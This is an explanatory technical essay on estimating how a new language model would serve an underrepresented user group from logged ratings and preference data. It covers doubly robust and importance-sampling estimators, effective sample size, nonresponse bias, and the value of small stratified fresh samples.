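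The *direct method* trains a reward model r̂(x, y) to predict ratings. The new model then answers the logged prompts, and the developer averages the predictions:

V_direct = average over logged prompts x of r̂(x, y′), with y′ drawn from π

This estimate often varies little from one log to the next, but it is biased if r̂ is wrong about the new answers.

*Importance sampling* keeps the real ratings and gives more weight to answers that the new model is more likely to write:

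V_IS = average over the log of w · s, where w = π(y|x)/π_log(y|x)

The method needs no reward model, but it needs the right probabilities, and its estimates vary enormously if the two models differ much.

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the reward model's prediction and uses the logged ratings to correct it:

V_DR = V_direct + average over the log of w · ( s − r̂(x, y) )

Suppose the old model gave B's tenants the short answer about rent 90% of the time, which satisfied 50% of them, and the longer answer 10% of the time, which satisfied 80%. The new model gives the longer answer 60% of the time. Satisfaction would therefore rise from 53% to 68%. Now suppose that the reward model learned mostly from group A and predicts 70% for the short answer and 60% for the longer one. Suppose also that the developer might mistakenly believe the old model gave the longer answer 20% of the time.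 With enough data, the three estimates would be:

| | Both inputs right | Reward model wrong | Probabilities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 68% | 64% | 68% | 64% |
| Importance sampling | 68% | 68% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Doubly robust | 68% | 68% | 68% | 61% |

With the wrong reward model, the direct method predicts that satisfaction will fall from 69% to 64%, when it actually rises. The doubly robust estimate is correct if either of its inputs is correct. Its bias depends on the product of the two inputs' errors, so the bias is small when both errors are small. If both are large, the estimate can be less accurate than the direct method's, as in the last column.

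### Why long answers use up the log

The tenant example has only two kinds of answer, but in a real language model, the weight for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. *VESPO* (2026), which concerns training on answers from an older model, notes that the product's variance grows exponentially with the answer's length. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the same problem as the "curse of the horizon", in which small changes to each token's probability compound until a few answers dominate the average.

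Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a variance of 0.01. The new model then typically makes a token about 10% more or less likely than the old one did, which is a modest change. If the ratios follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1, the average squared weight for an answer of T tokens is e^(0.01T). The effective sample size, as a share of the actual one, is therefore

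n_eff/n ≈ e^(−0.01T)

| Length of answer | Share of the sample left |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 61% |
| 200 tokens | 13.5% |
| 500 tokens | 0.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.005% |

Real models can do worse than this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with Llama 3.3 70B as the logging policy. For the same model with a different system prompt, the effective sample was 0.6% of the log, or about 30 answers. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, it was 0.7%. Even for a copy of the logging model with the same prompt, it was only 26%, although every weight should have been 1. The researchers had recalculated the probabilities through an outside service, and they suspect that differences in tokenization or randomness in the service corrupted them. A developer with its own model could record the probabilities as the model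 generates each answer, which should avoid much of this error.

Landesberg and Narayan also tried making the weights more even. This raised the effective sample size above 80%, but importance sampling still ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are, so a high value doesn't show that they are right. Setting every weight to 1 would give an effective sample size of 100%, but the estimate would then be the old model's average rating.

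Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios has a similar drawback. *VESPO* describes a training method, GSPO, that does this to limit the influence of length. For the 200-token answers above, nearly all the weights would lie within about 2% of 1, so an evaluation based on them would provide little information about the new model.

### What 100 ratings are worth

Suppose a log covers 200,000 interactions, 5% of them with members of B, and people rate 1% of answers. That leaves 10,000 interactions with B and 100 ratings. If the answers are 200 tokens long and the token ratios vary as above, the effective sample size is about 14. Near 50% satisfaction, the 95% margin of error is

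1.96 · √( 0.5 · 0.5/13.5 ) ≈ 0.27

or 27 percentage points in either direction. An estimate of 60% would be compatible with anything from 33% to 87%.

The same log gives a much more precise estimate for all users combined. Its 2,000 ratings have an effective sample size of about 270, which gives a margin of error of 6 points. A developer could therefore report a fairly precise overall improvement without being able to rule out a large loss for B. The log would have to cover about 5.7 million interactions to reduce B's margin of error to 5 points.

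The uncertainty is probably larger than 27 points, because the formula treats the weighted ratings like 14 ordinary ones. A few ratings with very large weights could determine the result, and another log of the same size might contain none of them. With 1,000-token answers, the estimate would depend almost entirely on a single rating.

Logs are more useful when the new model is nearly identical to the old one, when the answers are short, or when the choice is between a few fixed options. A developer could sometimes reduce the choice to a few options by sorting answers into types, such as those that ask where the tenant lives and those that don't. In the earlier example, with one answer of each type, the effective sample size would be about 26% of the log. But sorting answers this way assumes that the new model's answers of each type are as good as the old model's, which is often what the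 developer wants to find out.

### Answers the group never saw

Importance sampling also requires *overlap*, meaning the logging policy had some chance of writing every answer the new model might write. If the old model never asked B's tenants where they live, B's log contains no ratings of that question to reweight. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) note in *Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* that when no logged example could have come from the target distribution, we can infer little about that distribution.

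The formulas still produce a number, which can hide the problem. Suppose every tenant in B received the short answer and half were satisfied. The new model gives the short answer half the time and otherwise asks for a location. Each logged rating gets a weight of 0.5, so importance sampling estimates 25% satisfaction, which is right only if the question would satisfy nobody. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights and estimates 50%, which is right only if the question would satisfy half the tenants. The true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

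Near-misses are almost as bad. Landesberg and Narayan prove a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate of this kind. If a fraction α of the new model's answers falls in some region and a fraction β of the logged answers does, then

standard error ≥ σ · α / √(βn)

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the ratings in that region. If 90% of the new model's answers are of a kind that makes up 1% of the log, B's 100 ratings would include about one relevant example. With σ = 0.5, the standard error is at least 45 points, and no adjustment to the weights can reduce it.

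The overlap has to exist within B's own ratings. Without it, the direct method can still make a prediction by assuming that B resembles A, but we can't check that prediction against B's log.

Estimates from logged data can also be biased when an unrecorded factor affects both the answer people get and how they rate it. For example, a chatbot service might send a stronger model the questions that look difficult, without recording why. If difficult questions tend to get worse ratings, the stronger model will look worse than it is.

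*JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied such hidden factors in a simulation of debt collection, where the true results were known. Several estimators agreed closely with one another but underestimated the value of visiting the borrower by about a fifth, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right. The doubly robust intervals mostly missed the correct value. Estimates based only on decisions the simulator had made at random avoided the large error, but their intervals were about three times as wide. A developer could show some users a randomly chosen answer, but doing this for a random 1% of B's interactions would yield about one rating in the log above.

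### Rankings and preference pairs

Preference data need different formulas, because people compare answers instead of rating them separately. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) considers a log in which a model offers a ranked list of answers and a person reorders it. The paper defines a model's value as the chance that its first answer is also the person's favourite, and adapts all three estimators to this setting.

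They also found a way to reduce the variance of the weights. If people's preferences depend on which answers they see but not on the order, the developer can compare how likely each model is to offer the same set of answers in any order. For example, seven answers can be ordered in 5,040 ways but form only one set. If each list includes every possible answer, the weights calculated from sets all equal 1.

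In simulations with an accurate reward model, the doubly robust estimator based on sets had the lowest error. When the reward model was inaccurate enough, the direct method became worse than importance sampling. The researchers then took 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven answers, and used Phi-3's probabilities as the logging policy to evaluate mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. Importance sampling over sets worked best for lists of more than two answers. The direct method did well for pairs, apparently because most pairs were so evenly matched that predicting 50% every time was nearly right.

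These results probably don't carry over to open-ended chat, where two models almost never write the same text. The test avoided that problem by having each model choose from seven fixed answers, which let the researchers rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 over those seven. The researchers also didn't report results for groups of people.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often the new model's answers would beat the reference model's, assuming that the reference model wrote both answers in each logged pair. Let ĝ(a, b) be the predicted chance that answer a beats answer b, let z be 1 if y₁ won and 0 if y₂ did, and let y be a fresh answer from the new model. The three estimates are averages over the log of:

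- direct: ½ · [ ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂) ]
- importance sampling: ½ · [ w(y₁) · z + w(y₂) · (1 − z) ]
- doubly robust: the direct estimate + ½ · [ w(y₁) − w(y₂) ] · [ z − ĝ(y₁, y₂) ]

Training then maximizes the doubly robust estimate minus a KL penalty. With unlimited data, the estimate is correct if either the predictions ĝ or the reference model's probabilities are correct. The predictions don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

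The researchers tested the estimator on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the preferences and the correct win rate was 68.1%. With enough data, the error became small when either input was right. When both were wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 pairs. In a separate test on summaries of Reddit posts, the trained model beat seven alternatives to standard DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons, according to GPT-4o.

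The guarantee protects against an incorrect model of preferences, but not against a log with the wrong mix of people. It assumes that all the pairs come from a single population, so a "correct" ĝ describes the people in the log. In the earlier example, 55% of A and 20% of B prefer an answer against rent caps. Suppose the reference model argues each side half the time and the new model always argues against caps. In the 95/5 log, the new model's win rate is 51.6%, and the doubly robust estimate converges on that figure. With target shares of 70/30, the correct figure is 47.3%, so the reference model would win more often than the new one. A developer could add group weights to the formula, but the weights would also have to be correct.

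The guarantee also requires an upper limit on the weights, which is as impractical for long answers as global coverage is for DPO. In practice, Xu and colleagues clip very large weights, which introduces some bias.

The direct method also has a proven limit on its error when its reward model learns from people's choices (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024, *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The limit depends on how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the logged data, and under some conditions it is nearly as good as the limit for directly observed rewards. However, the proof assumes that everyone's choices follow the same reward function.

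### When dissatisfied users rate more often

So far, we have assumed that the people who rated answers are typical of their group. But users may rate an answer mainly when it is very good or very bad. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*, because whether a rating exists depends on what it would have been.

Suppose B's 100 ratings consist of 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down, out of 10,000 interactions. Each row of this table would produce exactly those totals:

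| Answers that satisfied B's members | Chance of a rating if satisfied | Chance of a rating if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 10.0% |

There are three unknowns and only two totals. More data would make the totals more precise but wouldn't show which row is right.

Comparisons between groups can also be wrong. If a fraction q of people are satisfied and dissatisfied people are κ times as likely to give a rating, the share of positive ratings is

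q / ( q + κ · (1 − q) )

Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B are satisfied. In A, dissatisfied members are four times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating (κ = 4). In B, both are equally likely to leave one (κ = 1), perhaps because B's members are more reluctant to complain. Then 50% of A's ratings and 60% of B's will be positive, so B will look better served than A although it is worse served.

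In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) measured how large such errors can be. They took answers from UltraFeedback and classed as satisfactory the 62.5% that GPT-4 had scored at least 7 out of 10. They then simulated users who were more likely to rate bad answers than good ones, by a different ratio for each of 18 topics, and tried to recover the 62.5% from the ratings.

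The table gives the errors in percentage points. "Topic weighting" weights each topic by its share of interactions instead of its share of ratings. The last two columns are for a statistical model in which satisfied and dissatisfied users can respond at different rates in each topic. The first of these columns uses almost no outside information about those rates, and the second uses rough estimates of them.

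| Highest possible κ | Raw average | Topic weighting | Model without outside information | Model with outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

Topic weighting works only when satisfaction doesn't affect who responds, and group weights would have the same limitation. Using outside information means assuming that dissatisfied users respond more often. This helps a great deal when they do, but makes the estimate worse when they don't.

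How well a model fits the ratings is also a poor guide to its accuracy. At a maximum κ of 10, a simple model that ignored the effect of satisfaction predicted the feedback totals almost as well as the best model, but its estimate was 26 points too low, compared with 8 points for the best model.

The test probably overstates how well the best model performs, because the model's outside information put satisfied users' response rate at about 7%, which was also the average rate in the simulation. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers can estimate such rates from a product's total thumbs up and thumbs down. But those totals don't separate satisfaction from willingness to respond, so this shortcut assumes that about half of users are satisfied. If 80% were, the true κ would be four times the shortcut's estimate. The researchers argue that the model allows enough uncertainty to cope with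 such errors. In 50 repeated simulations, its 95% intervals always contained the right answer, but their median width was about 40 points.

The method could also miss a small group entirely. Its clustering step discarded 49% of the interactions because their prompts didn't fit a dense enough topic. Prompts in a rare dialect, or about a subject that mainly concerns a small group, could be especially likely to be discarded.

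### Judging a correction with the log it corrects

A developer with too few ratings may use a reward model to score the new answers, but this is circular if the reward model was trained on the skewed log. In the earlier example, where 80% of A and 20% of B prefer the first of two answers, a reward model fitted to the 95/5 log predicts that any user will choose the first answer 77% of the time. A correction that gave B's members the second answer would please 80% of them, but the reward model would score it as worse.

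Reweighting the reward model doesn't solve this. If the correction and the judge rely on the same group weights and the same 500 pairs from B, any error in those weights or pairs will affect both.

Setting aside part of the log for testing doesn't show how well the new model serves B either. A random tenth would contain about 50 pairs from B, which gives a margin of error of 14 points. Those pairs would also come from the same kinds of people as the rest of the log and concern the old model's answers. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) give a medical example of how such tests can mislead in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained models to predict heart problems using patients whom doctors had selected for an invasive test. The models did well on tested patients but worse than chance on untested ones, although the researchers had to use a different outcome for the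 untested patients because they had no test results.

A judge from outside the log may be better, but the developer has to check it against B's own ratings. Landesberg and Narayan propose adjusting an inexpensive judge's scores to match a few more trustworthy ratings, then checking for remaining errors in each new model. In their experiment, the adjusted judge ordered pairs of configurations correctly 94% of the time. Adding logged data through a doubly robust estimator didn't help. For a deliberately unhelpful chatbot, the check showed that the judge's scores were 31 points too high. GPT-5 provided the trustworthy ratings, so the experiment didn't test how well the judge would predict people's opinions.

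The check needs to cover each group separately, because errors in different groups can cancel out. If a judge scores group B 19 points too high and group A 1 point too low, its average error is zero in a sample that is 95% A and 5% B. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 trustworthy ratings for each model or subgroup. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 40 points, 100 ratings give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is enough to detect the 19-point error but not a 5-point one.

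### What a small fresh sample adds

The developer can generate as many answers from the new model as it likes, so all it lacks is B's ratings of them. Asking a random sample of B's members avoids probability ratios and doesn't require the old model to have written similar answers. For a 95% margin of 5 points near 50% satisfaction, the number of ratings needed is

n = 1.96² · 0.5 · 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

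These 384 ratings would be as informative about B as the log of 5.7 million interactions, even if that log had no missing answers and no bias in who responded. A margin of error of 10 points would require only 96 ratings.

The developer should stratify the sample, as HUMAINE did, by recruiting a fixed number of people from each group. A simple random sample of users would need about 7,700 people to include 384 from a 5% group, whereas recruiting 384 from each of A and B takes 768. The developer can then weight the two groups' results by their target shares. With 70/30 shares, the overall margin of error is just under 4 percentage points.

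To find out whether a correction helped, the developer could ask B's members to choose between an answer from the old model and one from the new, shown in random order and without labels. If they prefer the new model's answer 60% of the time, about 194 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 55% preference takes about 780.

These numbers are for one rating per person. If 40 people make ten choices each, and the correlation between any two choices by the same person is 0.1, the 400 choices are worth about 210 independent ones. Checking many groups also costs more and makes false alarms more likely. With 20 groups and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level.

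A judge can reduce the number of ratings needed from B. The developer averages the judge's scores over many new answers, then adds the average difference between B's ratings and the judge's scores on the smaller sample that B rated. If the judge's scores explain half the variance in B's ratings, about 190 ratings would give the same precision as 384 without the judge. A poor judge would reduce the number only slightly, but B's ratings would still correct its average error.

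A fresh sample can also make the old log more useful. If the sample shows that 80% of B's members are satisfied with the current model, only the third row of the table of response rates fits. The developer could then use that row's rates to interpret B's future clicks, as long as B's members keep responding the same way.

Some of the people invited won't reply, and they may differ from those who do. If 60% reply and 70% of them are satisfied, satisfaction among everyone invited could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. Paying people or offering help with the software could narrow that range by raising the response rate, but collecting more replies at the same rate would not.
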